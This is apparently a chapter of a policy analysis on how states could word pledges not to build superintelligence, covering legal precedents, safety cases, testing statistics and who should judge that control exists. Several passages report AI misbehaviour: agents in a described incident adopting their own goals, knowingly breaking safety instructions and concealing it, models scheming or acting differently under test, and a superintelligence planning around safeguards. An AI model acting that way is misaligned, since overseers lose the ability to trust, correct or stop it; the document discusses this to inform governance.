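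Drafters can combine conditional and unconditional wording, as the Sanders-Casar bill does with its permanent ban on superintelligence and its temporary pause on other advanced AI. Sanders also introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate, which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. The halt would continue if Congress did nothing, but Congress could also end it by passing a weak law and claiming that it protects the public. A pledge with this kind of condition offers other states little reassurance, because the pledging government can meet the condition by itself.

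### What each kind of wording risks

An unconditional pledge is clear and hard to reinterpret because it has no condition to argue about. But a government can get out of it only by breaking it. If researchers learn to control superintelligence in 20 years and expect it to cure most diseases, voters might well elect a government that promises to abandon the pledge.

A government with a conditional pledge could build superintelligence once developers can reliably control it, and still keep its word. The pledge is also easier for a cabinet to adopt and defend, since ministers don't have to give up the possible benefits forever. But ministers who want to build may declare too early that developers have met the condition. They can then claim to have kept the pledge, and other states may take longer to object than they would after an open breach.

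A reciprocity condition protects a state from being the only one to hold back, but it can make a single breach much worse. If four states each hold back only while the other three do, one breach releases the other three from their pledges, and there could then be four uncontrolled projects instead of one. Without the condition, those three states would still be bound, though their governments would come under heavy pressure to follow the one that broke its pledge.

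### China's promise about nuclear weapons

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued that day, declared that China would "never at any time and under any circumstances" be the first to use nuclear weapons. China also proposed a summit at which all nuclear powers would promise not to use them, but it did not make its own promise conditional on the summit.

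China's promise has lasted. The government repeated it in its *Statement on security assurances* (1995), and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs referred to it again in 2024. The South China Morning Post's *China backs ‘no first use’ nuclear policy* reported that Sha Zukang, a former disarmament ambassador, suggested in 2021 that Beijing "fine-tune" the policy, but the government stood by it. The wording probably helped it last, because adding any exception to "under any circumstances" would be an obvious retreat.

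China has also made a conditional offer. According to *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, China proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each cut their nuclear arsenals by half and permanently stop testing, improving and manufacturing nuclear weapons, after which China would be willing to do the same. The offer left China free to continue its own programme until both countries had acted.

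China has not broken its 1964 promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but this is limited evidence that the promise restrains it, since no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Outsiders cannot check in advance whether China would keep the promise in a desperate war. The promise also didn't stop China from building more weapons, whereas a superintelligence pledge has to restrict building.

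The word "first" makes the Chinese promise less unconditional than it looks, because it leaves China free to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. Drafters of a superintelligence pledge should not copy that word. If Estmark promised only not to be the first to build superintelligence, the pledge would let it build one as soon as another country had, even if nobody could control either system.

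### The American promise about anti-satellite tests

In April 2022 the United States gave up destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite tests, in which a missile fired from the Earth destroys a satellite. The debris can stay in orbit for years. Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* puts the debris from a Russian test in November 2021 at more than 1,800 trackable pieces. The International Space Station had to move to avoid some of it in June 2022.

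The White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022) states a commitment "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". The commitment has no end date and doesn't depend on what Russia or China does. Harris called on other countries to make the same commitment.

Almost every word narrows the US promise not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests. "Destructive" leaves room for tests against simulated targets, as Panda and Silverstein (2022) pointed out in *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift*. "Direct-ascent" leaves out weapons that attack from orbit. Because the promise covers only testing, the United States may still develop such missiles and even use them in a war. The promise also doesn't cover jamming, so it would not be broken by the three electronic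 jammers that The Washington Times (2026) reported in February the US Space Force was deploying.

The destructive anti-satellite tests that the United States did give up are easy to see. The State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022). Trackers catalogue each piece of debris from such tests. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) counts 6,904 pieces from American, Russian, Chinese and Indian tests, of which 2,773 were still in orbit.

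Other governments quickly copied the promise not to test anti-satellite weapons, and 37 had done so by January 2025. In December 2022, the UN General Assembly called on all states to join them. But most of the early followers gave up little. When Britain and South Korea joined in October 2022, the United States was the only one of the seven participants that had demonstrated an anti-satellite weapon, according to Data Center Dynamics' *UK and South Korea pledge not to conduct anti-satellite weapons tests*. Russia and China had not joined.

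The United States also gave up fairly little by making its promise. Some critics wanted to keep the option open, but Panda and Silverstein replied that the country had in effect followed this policy since 2008 and would find other weapons more useful.

This limits how far the example applies to a superintelligence pledge. Estmark can copy the narrow wording, such as by naming a maximum size for training runs, but a training run leaves no debris that other countries can count. A leading AI power would also be giving up something it has no obvious way to replace. The example shows that a government can start a norm without waiting for its rivals, but it is much weaker evidence that the rivals will follow.

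### When a declaration binds a state in law

A government can bind itself under international law just by making a declaration. The main precedent comes from a dispute over French nuclear tests in the South Pacific. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, to stop France from testing in the atmosphere. France refused to take part in the proceedings.

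The French government then began to announce a change of plan. In June 1974 its embassy told New Zealand that the atmospheric tests that summer would "in the normal course of events" be the last. New Zealand regarded this phrase as an escape clause. In July the French president left it out when he told a press conference that the round would be the last. The defence minister also left it out in October, and agreed that he had when someone pointed this out.

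The International Court of Justice (1974) held that these statements, taken together, bound France to stop. By nine votes to six, it found that it had nothing left to decide in New Zealand's case, and it gave a parallel judgment the same day in *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974). The test was whether France had shown an intention to bind itself. France had received nothing in return for its promise, and no other state had formally accepted it, but the court considered neither necessary. It also did not matter that New Zealand's prime minister had publicly denied that France had given any firm assurance.

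The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of legal experts, drew on these judgments to write ten Guiding Principles on such declarations. A declaration binds a state only if its terms are clear and specific, and if the scope of the obligation is in doubt, the narrower reading applies. If Estmark says it "hopes to avoid" superintelligence, it has promised nothing. If it promises not to build superintelligence but leaves the word undefined, a court would probably choose a meaning that leaves Estmark more freedom. The principle of human control in the September 2026 call published by the President of the Republic of Finland is unlikely to bind anyone, because it doesn't name anything that a signatory must do or stop doing.

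Whether a pledge binds the state also depends on who makes it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind a state by virtue of their office. Other officials can do so within their own field if they have the authority. A technology minister might qualify, but the director of Estmark's National AI Institute probably would not. A commitment that is defective under domestic law may still hold internationally. For example, a 1952 note in which Colombia's foreign minister recognised Venezuelan sovereignty over the Los Monjes islands was nullified under Colombian law because he had no authority to write it. The Commission noted that Colombia had still not challenged the commitment internationally.

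A leader's pledge has the same legal effect whether it is spoken or written. Publicity does matter, because a declaration addressed to the whole world is good evidence that the state intends to bind itself, and other states can then rely on it. But not every public promise is legally binding. Harris announced the anti-satellite commitment in a speech, but a vice president is not among the three officials whose office alone is enough to bind the state. The White House also aimed to establish a "norm", which suggests a political commitment more than a legal one.

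Rubin, a scholar at the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy, expected leaders to consult the court's ruling before declaring a future policy. They could use it to create an obligation or avoid one. A government that wanted its pledge to have legal force could remove most of the doubt by adding, "Estmark intends this declaration to bind it under international law."

A state can sometimes withdraw a binding declaration, but not arbitrarily. The Commission lists three considerations: any terms in the declaration about withdrawal, how far other states have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. A state would most obviously cite a rival's breakthrough under the third. The Commission would apply the strict limits of treaty law to that claim, under which a state can generally rely only on a change it did not foresee. If Estmark's pledge expressly covers a rival's breakthrough,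 its government will find it much harder to use one as an excuse to withdraw.

A legal obligation makes a pledge harder to abandon but does not guarantee that anyone can enforce it. A state that wanted to sue Estmark would need a court with jurisdiction, and Estmark may never have accepted any court's jurisdiction. In January 1974 France withdrew from the treaty that New Zealand had relied on to bring its case, although the judges said the withdrawal alone would not stop New Zealand from returning to court if France broke its word.

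A state cannot impose duties on other states by declaration. But it can sometimes start a rule that they come to accept, as President Truman did in 1945 when he claimed rights over the American continental shelf. Other governments made similar claims, and a 1958 treaty adopted the principle.

### Three pledges and two events

Suppose that Estmark now has a national laboratory near the front of AI development, and that its main rival is another invented country, Corvania. The laboratory is working within the limits on training and research that Estmark has set. Estmark's cabinet is considering three drafts. The first is permanent:

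> Estmark will never build superintelligence, or allow anyone under its authority to build it, whatever other states do.

The second is conditional on control:

> Estmark will not build superintelligence, or allow anyone under its authority to build it, until an independent panel finds that people can reliably control it. This applies whatever other states do.

The third is conditional on both control and reciprocity:

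> Estmark will not build superintelligence, or allow anyone under its authority to build it, until an independent panel finds that people can reliably control it. If Corvania is building superintelligence, Estmark may suspend this promise 90 days after publishing its evidence.

Now Corvania announces that its newest AI can design its own successors without human help, and Corvania expects to have superintelligence within a year. Under the first draft, Estmark's promise doesn't change. Ministers who want to build superintelligence too have to break the promise openly, and the words "whatever other states do" leave them little legal excuse.

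The second draft has the same immediate result, because Corvania's progress is not evidence that people can control what it is building. But the pressure would move to the panel. Ministers who wanted to join the race without admitting a breach might ask it to decide in weeks instead of years, or replace members who refused.

Under the third draft, ministers have a lawful way out. They first have to decide whether the announcement is true, since Corvania may be exaggerating to impress investors or frighten its neighbours. Having to publish evidence makes it harder to act on a rumour, and the 90 days give diplomats some time. If Corvania doesn't back down, Estmark may build a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control. That might deny Corvania a monopoly, but there would then be a second system that could escape human control.

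In the other event, Estmark's national laboratory announces that it has solved the problem of control, because its researchers can now direct, correct and stop every model they have tested. Under the first draft, the pledge would still apply even if the researchers are right, so Estmark would have to give up a safe superintelligence or break the pledge.

Under the second draft, the announcement starts an examination in which the laboratory has to convince the panel that a method which works on today's models would also work on a much more capable one. How well the draft works depends almost entirely on who sits on the panel and what evidence they require, because a panel of the laboratory's former employees might approve the method with little scrutiny.

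The third draft works the same way at home but creates an extra problem abroad. Suppose Corvania has copied it, with the names exchanged. If Estmark's panel approves and Estmark begins to build, Corvania can suspend its own promise even if it has no method of control, unless Estmark shares its method or the clause makes an exception for a state whose panel has approved.

A better version would apply the reciprocity condition only to Estmark's precautionary limits, meaning its cap on training runs and its ban on AI projects that have doubled the pace of research:

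> If Corvania is building superintelligence, Estmark may suspend its limits on training and research 90 days after publishing its evidence. Estmark will still not build superintelligence until an independent panel finds that people can reliably control it.

Estmark could then keep pace with Corvania almost up to superintelligence, and Corvania's breach would not by itself permit Estmark to build an uncontrolled one. But Estmark would be working very close to a threshold that nobody can locate exactly. It would also have lost the race while keeping its promise if Corvania built a superintelligence and managed to control it.

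## Who would judge that control has been achieved, and on what evidence

Estmark's later drafts leave the decision to an independent panel, but they don't settle who sits on it or what evidence it needs. A lenient panel could end the conditional pledge within weeks, while one that demanded certainty would make it permanent.

### Arguing that a system is safe enough

In aviation and nuclear power, engineers who want to operate a dangerous system often write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the system is safe enough. AI researchers have taken a strong interest in the method since 2024. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition by Buhl and colleagues, who ask whether a system is "safe enough to deploy in a given way".

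Suppose Estmark's national laboratory wants to show that people could control a superintelligence it plans to build. Its safety case would mainly claim that operators can direct, correct and stop the system. Narrower claims would support this, for example that operators can shut down every running copy within ten minutes. The evidence for the shutdown claim might be records of 500 drills on earlier systems. The laboratory would also have to argue that the drills resemble a real emergency. A good reviewer would probably challenge that argument first, because the systems in the drills may have had no reason to resist shutdown.

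The easiest safety case to defend is that a system couldn't do serious harm even if it tried. Researchers at Britain's AISI have sketched such an argument for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind has made one about scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal while appearing to cooperate, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of it. Nobody could make this argument for a superintelligence, because it would by definition be better than any human at hacking, persuasion and planning. Its developers would have to show something much harder, either that their safeguards would hold if it worked against them or that it would not work against them.

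Safety cases also suit AI less well than they suit aircraft. The traditional method relies on clear system boundaries, a stable design and known ways of failing, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). An AI model's abilities emerge unpredictably from training, and its behaviour varies with the instructions it receives. Its risks also change when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools, so a safety case for the March version may be of little use to a panel judging the June version. Lee and colleagues propose standard templates that developers can revise as a system changes.

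Buhl and colleagues' definition concerns deployment, but a superintelligence pledge forbids building the system, so the panel needs a safety case before training starts, when there is no system to examine. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* makes the related criticism that researchers tend to write safety cases for AI alignment after developing a system, instead of using them throughout its life to find and reduce hazards. Aguirre wants governments to require licences, with companies having to show that a system is controllable before they develop it and again before they release it.

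### How many tests would be enough

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests, and the number of trials limits how low a failure rate they can establish. Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once p is higher than about 3/n. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

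| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate consistent with the record, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The third row matches the limit that Arthur Compton set for the first atomic test. To support a claim of a one-in-a-million failure rate, testers need about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in total, with no further failures.

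A large laboratory could run three million trials. If each took an hour, a thousand copies of the system working in parallel would finish in 125 days. Making the trials independent and similar to real use is much harder. Ten thousand slight variations on one test may all miss the same weakness, and the panel would then learn little more from them than from a single trial. Testers also can't safely give a superintelligence a real opportunity to escape human control, which is the situation that matters most, because a failure in that trial would itself be the catastrophe.

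A failure rate of one in a million may also be too high. At that rate, a system that carried out a billion tasks a day would fail a thousand times a day. Most of those failures might be trivial, such as a wrong date in an email, but the panel would have to know whether any could lead to people losing control of the system.

Current assessments give little reason to trust the tests. The international safety report of February 2026, which more than 100 experts helped write, found that tests before release do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. That was a sensible precaution, but it shows how hard it is to rule out even a fairly specific danger in a system that already exists.

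In its preliminary report in July, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described several further problems. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training. Many tests have become so easy that they can't distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. Methods for testing agents, which carry out long tasks without direct supervision, are underdeveloped. Models can also behave differently in tests than in real use.

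Another weakness is that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The panel contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, which independent assessors examine to a common standard. It concluded that without such assessors, confidence that AI is safe depends largely on developers' goodwill.

### Whether anyone can prove control in advance

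Some critics of conditional pledges go further and argue that nobody can prove control of a superior intelligence in advance, because evidence from weaker systems applies to it only if it fails in the same ways. It may not, because a system that understands its safeguards can plan around them, and the people who designed the safeguards can't list the strategies of something that thinks better than they do. Similarly, a casual chess player facing a grandmaster can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict how. In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI left open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them.

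On his blog, thezvi, Mowshowitz asks for a very low risk, "Not zero, but far lower than it is now", and doesn't think a pledge needs proof. Engineers understand steel and loads well enough to calculate whether a new bridge design will stand, so they don't have to build three million bridges and count the collapses.

This reply is sound if AI researchers can find something comparable to the engineers' understanding of steel. They would have to explain why a method of control works and show that the explanation still applies to a much more capable system. A good record would not be enough. Even if a method had worked on ten generations of AI in a row, that would statistically rule out only failure rates above about 26%, and only on the assumption that the eleventh generation resembles the first ten, which a superintelligence would not.

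They have some tools for this. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considers this promising as long as the written steps reflect what the model is really doing and people can follow them. Researchers can also train a second, simpler program on a model's internal activity to answer questions such as whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can check such a program only if the developer gives them access to that internal activity.

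A panel could test the researchers' understanding by asking for predictions. For each new model, the laboratory would first write down how it expected the model to respond when operators corrected it or shut it down, including in situations nobody had tried before. The panel would then run the tests itself. A laboratory whose predictions were often wrong could not credibly claim that it could control a superintelligence. Years of correct predictions would make that claim much stronger, but would not prove it.

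If researchers never reach that level of understanding, the panel has to keep refusing. A government that couldn't accept an indefinite wait should say so before it pledges, or it will be tempted to replace the panel.

### The candidates

The developer should write the safety case, since it knows its system best and can examine every part of it. But it also has the most to gain from approval, so someone else should judge the case. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case is a small example of this, although a reviewer invited by the company has less power than a regulator who can refuse permission.

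The pledging government can give itself a legal right to examine any laboratory on its territory. But it may want a superintelligence for its economy or its army, and rivals would suspect it of approving too early. It may also not have the staff to make a sound decision. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

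A few governments have set up AI security institutes to build this expertise. The British institute, AISI, can test American models before release, but its access depends partly on the US government. In October 2026 that government dropped a request that American laboratories withhold new models from AISI, according to *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026). If a pledge named AISI as its judge, a similar request in future could leave it unable to judge an American system.

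Estmark could borrow experts from several institutes through their international network, which would make the judges less dependent on any one government. But China was not a founding member when the network was formed in November 2024, so it would have little reason to trust the network's verdict on an American or British superintelligence.

A new agency could have permanent staff, its own laboratories and a right of access guaranteed by treaty. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In an appeal that the President of Finland published in September, leaders urged states to explore an institution with some similar powers. The comparison is only partly apt, because IAEA inspectors check that states haven't diverted nuclear material to weapons, largely by measuring and accounting for it. They don't license reactors; national regulators do that. An AI agency would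 have to decide whether a new kind of system was safe to build, while competing for staff with the richest companies in the world. It would also take time to set up. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in 1953, and the IAEA began work in 1957.

Rival states could be judges too, with a veto over ending the pledge. Corvania would search hard for faults in Estmark's system, because it would also suffer if the system escaped human control. But it would have an equally strong motive to reject a safe system, since approval would let Estmark win the race. Estmark would also have to reveal valuable methods to its main competitor. A compromise would let Corvania appoint some of the judges and publish their objections, but not block a decision alone.

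### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the closest existing thing to a neutral judge. The UN General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and the Assembly appointed 40 of them in February 2026. No more than two members may share a nationality, and the first panel has two Americans, two Chinese and one Russian. Members serve as individuals, not as government representatives, and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could bias them. The UN does not review or approve their findings.

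The panel assesses evidence in an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and in briefs on urgent issues. It plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. It does not recommend policies, and it cannot set or enforce rules. Its mandate also excludes military AI, so it could not judge whether people were able to control a superintelligence built by an army, which might be the most dangerous case.

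Estmark could still use the panel's work without changing the panel's mandate. It could promise to keep the restraint at least until the panel found in an annual report that reliable methods of control existed. The panel would still give a scientific opinion, as it does now, and Estmark would decide what to do in response. But if a finding could allow someone to build a superintelligence, panel members might become more cautious or come under pressure from governments and companies.

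In its September 2026 brief on the break-in at Hugging Face, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The panel was most concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Its evidence was incomplete, and it didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also didn't treat its uncertainty as a sign that AI would remain controllable. A body judging whether control has been achieved should reason in the same way.

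The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explains in its summary that the brief relied on what the two companies had disclosed, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research. These sources were enough to draw lessons from an incident that was already public, but a panel that had to approve a superintelligence would need its own access to the laboratory, including to results the company would prefer to keep private.

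Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) dispute the panel's reading of the incident in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the agents' behaviour was foreseeable because the developer gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and left the rules weak or unenforced. They object to describing the agents as if they had intentions, and they would hold the company liable instead of looking mainly for a technical fix. They also criticise the panel as opaque.

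If they are right, a judging body that examined only the model would overlook much of the danger. A well-behaved model can still cause harm if its owner is careless, so the evidence should cover the company's security, incentives and record of following its own rules. The panel doesn't entirely neglect this. Qinghua Lu, a panel member and one of Lee's co-authors, called for assurance that covers "both the AI itself and the system around it". But the model would still need to be examined even if the company were better managed, since no company could supervise a superintelligence closely enough to make its goals irrelevant.

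Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the panel's warning without criticism in *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026). This is a small sign that China might accept the panel's scientific authority, though the report doesn't commit it to anything. The US government seems less receptive. President Trump opposes international schemes to govern AI, and his administration would be very unlikely to let a body with two Americans among its 40 members decide what American companies may build.

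| Candidate | Expertise | Access | Independence | Acceptability to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Highest | Complete | Very low | Very low |
| The pledging government | Low in most countries | As much as its laws provide | Low if it wants the system | Low |
| National AI security institutes and their network | High in a few countries | Depends on developers and other governments | Moderate | Higher among allies |
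| The UN panel | Broad | None of its own | High | Perhaps acceptable to China, doubtful for the United States |
| A new international agency | It would have to recruit experts | As much as its members grant | High if its funding is secure | High if rivals help design it |
| Rival states with a veto | High if they have frontier developers | Limited by fear of spying | High, but with a motive to refuse | High |

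### What counts as broad scientific consensus

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence asks for "broad scientific consensus" but doesn't name a judge, so someone still has to decide which scientists count and how many must agree.

Suppose a government surveys 1,000 AI researchers, 100 of whom study how to control advanced AI. Of the other 900, 85% expect the national laboratory's method to work, but only 40% of the specialists do. Ministers could fairly describe the overall figure of 80.5% as a broad consensus, even though most of those who know the subject best don't expect the method to work.

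Counting only specialists wouldn't solve the problem. Some specialists study AI control because they already think AI is dangerous, so they may be harder to persuade than the evidence warrants. Others work for the companies that want approval. If Estmark excluded everyone with a financial interest, it might lose many of the people who understand the most capable systems. It would probably do better to include some of them, publish their interests and stop them from forming a majority.

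The existing surveys don't measure this kind of consensus. In the 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. The other 62% didn't necessarily think AI was safe, since someone who answered 5% would also be in that group. The survey question was about AI in general, whereas Estmark's panel would have to ask about a particular system and method of control. It could ask, for instance, "Do you expect operators to be able to stop every copy of this system at any time in the next ten years?"

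Choosing what share of the experts must agree is just as difficult. If Estmark demanded unanimity, one stubborn scientist, or one with loyalties to Corvania, could prolong the pledge forever. If it required only a simple majority, the laboratory could go ahead while 49% of the experts expected a disaster. Even a 90% majority may not be enough. If nine of ten equally credible experts see no risk and the tenth puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, their average estimate is 1%, more than 3,000 times Compton's limit.

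The UN panel's July report represents a "broad consensus" of its members, none of whom had to endorse every point. That standard is reasonable for a survey of evidence but would be risky for a decision to allow superintelligence, because the one point a member doubted might be whether the shutdown mechanism works. Estmark's panel should therefore vote separately on each important claim in the safety case and publish the reasons of anyone who disagrees.

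Experts may continue to disagree widely. Tucker and colleagues quote the panel's observation that some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible while others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. A vote may therefore depend more on who picked the voters than on how safe the system is. Estmark could reduce this problem by asking panel members, before they saw the laboratory's results, what evidence would change their minds. It would then be easier to tell whether they had been persuaded by new evidence or by a minister.

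### What counts as strong public buy-in

The second condition in the 2025 Statement is "strong public buy-in", since the public would bear the risk. People might object even to a superintelligence that experts could control, because it might put most people out of work or give a few officials enormous power. Scientists have no special authority to decide whether those outcomes are acceptable.

In the Future of Life Institute's US poll, 64% wanted to wait until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, and 5% supported the status quo. The gap is far too wide to be explained by sampling error, since even a random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The poll is good evidence that the prohibition was popular with Americans, but it doesn't show whether they would want to lift it later.

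Some people who agreed with the poll's wording may have meant "go ahead once the scientists are satisfied". Others may never want superintelligence and may have agreed only because this was the closest answer. The two groups would disagree once the scientists gave their approval, and the 64% figure doesn't show how large each group is. The first group has arguably consented in advance, which would make a separate test of public support unnecessary, but the second group has not consented.

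A government could easily word a later poll to get the answer it wanted. Estmark could ask, "Should we use a safe new technology to cure cancer?" or "Should we build a machine that could outwit everyone on Earth?" Both questions might describe the same system. A fairer poll would state the main benefits and dangers, use wording that supporters and opponents had agreed on, and repeat the question over several months, because opinion may shift quickly after a medical breakthrough or an accident.

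Parliament has some advantages over a poll. Its members can hear witnesses, read the panel's dissenting opinions and attach conditions to their approval, and voters can vote them out afterwards. But a government with a comfortable majority might get its way whatever the public thinks, and companies can lobby a few hundred legislators more easily than millions of citizens. Requiring approval from two-thirds of parliament would usually force the government to persuade some of its opponents.

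A referendum gives every voter a direct say, but it reduces a complicated choice to yes or no and could pass with only 51% of the vote. Voters who regretted their decision might have no way to reverse it once a superintelligence existed. Estmark could therefore reasonably require a larger majority than it would for a tax change, perhaps 60% with a minimum turnout.

None of these methods lets people outside Estmark take part in the decision, though they would face the same danger if its superintelligence escaped control. If Estmark had five million voters, they would make up about 0.06% of the world's population. Consulting everyone else isn't practical, and some governments don't let their own citizens vote freely. Approval from foreign scientists or an international agency could partly protect those people's interests, but it wouldn't amount to their consent.

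Whichever method Estmark chooses, the scientific decision should come first. Voters can't sensibly accept a risk until they know how large it is, and a vote in favour would put the panel under heavy pressure to agree.

### Requiring five approvals

Since every candidate has a serious weakness, Estmark might require several of them to approve. Suppose it names five: its own National AI Institute, a foreign institute, the UN panel with a wider mandate, a new international agency and a team that Corvania appoints. Suppose also that each wrongly approves 20% of unsafe systems. If their errors are independent, all five would wrongly approve about 0.03% of unsafe systems (0.2^5), or roughly one in 3,000.

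Requiring all five approvals would also block many safe systems. If each body wrongly refuses a safe system 20% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that a safe system gets all five approvals is 0.8^5, or about 33%. About two out of three safe systems would stay forbidden, and people would go without any cures or inventions those systems might have produced.

The figure of 0.03% is almost certainly too optimistic, because the five bodies would share errors. They would probably read the same safety case, use similar tests and rely on data from the same laboratory. If 10% of unsafe systems have a flaw so well hidden that all five bodies miss it, and the bodies err independently on the rest at a rate of about 11%, each body still wrongly approves 20% of unsafe systems overall. The chance that all five approve an unsafe system is then about 10%, more than 300 times the original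 figure.

| Approvals needed | Unsafe system passes, independent errors | Unsafe system passes, some shared errors | Safe system passes, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body, with no others consulted | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 11% | 94% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 10.1% | 74% |
| Five of five | 0.03% | 10% | 33% |

When the bodies share errors, raising the requirement from three approvals to five reduces the chance that an unsafe system passes only from 11% to 10%, but still blocks most of the safe systems that would have passed with three. Estmark would gain much more by making the bodies' errors less alike. Each body could design its own tests and keep them secret from the laboratory, and one could only look for faults.

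Corvania's team would probably not make errors at the same rate as the others. If it refused a safe system 80% of the time to hold Estmark back, the chance of all five bodies approving that system would drop from 33% to 8%. Under a four-of-five rule, the other four could approve the system without Corvania.

A laboratory that fails might also apply again. Under the four-of-five rule, an unsafe system has a 0.7% chance of passing if errors are independent, and about a 6.5% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. A pledge should therefore stop laboratories from resubmitting the same safety case until it passes by chance.

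Estmark could add this to its pledge:

> A superintelligence counts as reliably controllable only when at least four of the five bodies named here, each using its own tests, have found that operators can direct, correct and stop the proposed system, and that the chance of losing control of it is below one in a million a year. Each body will publish its reasons and any dissent. A laboratory that fails may apply again only with substantial new evidence. After the bodies approve, the restraint ends only if two-thirds of parliament agrees.

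The bodies could not establish the one-in-a-million figure by testing alone, so a laboratory would also have to explain why its method of control works. An honest panel would refuse any application made today. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that the world lacked reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, and those systems were much weaker than a superintelligence would be.

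## Applying the pledge to companies that are pursuing superintelligence

When a judging body refuses an application, someone still has to enforce the decision. Estmark's laboratory belongs to the state, so ministers could close it. The leading American and Chinese laboratories mostly belong to companies. If either government promised only that "the state will not build superintelligence", it would give up very little, because the state probably was not going to build it.

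### A duty to prohibit and prevent

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 deals with a similar problem in two steps. In Article I, each member state promises never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons itself. Article IV also requires each member to "prohibit and prevent" these activities within its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control.

A state can prohibit something by passing a law against it, but preventing it takes more work. A government that outlawed superintelligence but never asked why a company had bought 200,000 AI chips would be neglecting prevention. The words about jurisdiction and control could also cover a data centre that an Estmark company rents abroad, which the original statement did not cover.

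The convention lets each government choose its own measures, and some governments were slow. Britain made biological weapons a crime in 1974, before it ratified the treaty. The United States ratified in 1975, but Congress did not pass a criminal law to carry out Article IV until 1990. Estmark could avoid a delay like that by putting a deadline in its pledge:

> Until the bodies named here find that people can reliably control superintelligence, Estmark will not build it, and will prohibit and prevent anyone else from building it within its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. Within six months, the government will ask parliament to make this a crime and to name an official who can order a company to stop a training run.

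Because the pledge still covers the state itself, it would also rule out a secret project run by Estmark's army.

### The companies and the help they get

Several American companies have openly made superintelligence their goal. Sam Altman called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). Mark Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) that developing it was "now in sight", and Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs. Microsoft formed a superintelligence team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, who wants a "humanist" version that stays under human control. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has announced no product other than superintelligence. It has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, so an American ban that applied only within the United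 States might just move its work to Israel.

In China, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual conference in September 2025 that artificial general intelligence was only a starting point and the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. He expected AI to reach it by improving itself. DeepSeek says it is aiming for artificial general intelligence. Kyle Chan's testimony that Chinese policymakers are not aiming even for general intelligence may still be correct, since companies can have plans that their government doesn't share. In that case, a Chinese promise about the state's own conduct would not require Beijing to change its plans and would leave Alibaba free to continue.

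Other developers avoid the word "superintelligence". Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers "powerful AI", meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies. Because companies use different terms, a law has to apply to what they build, regardless of what their executives call it.

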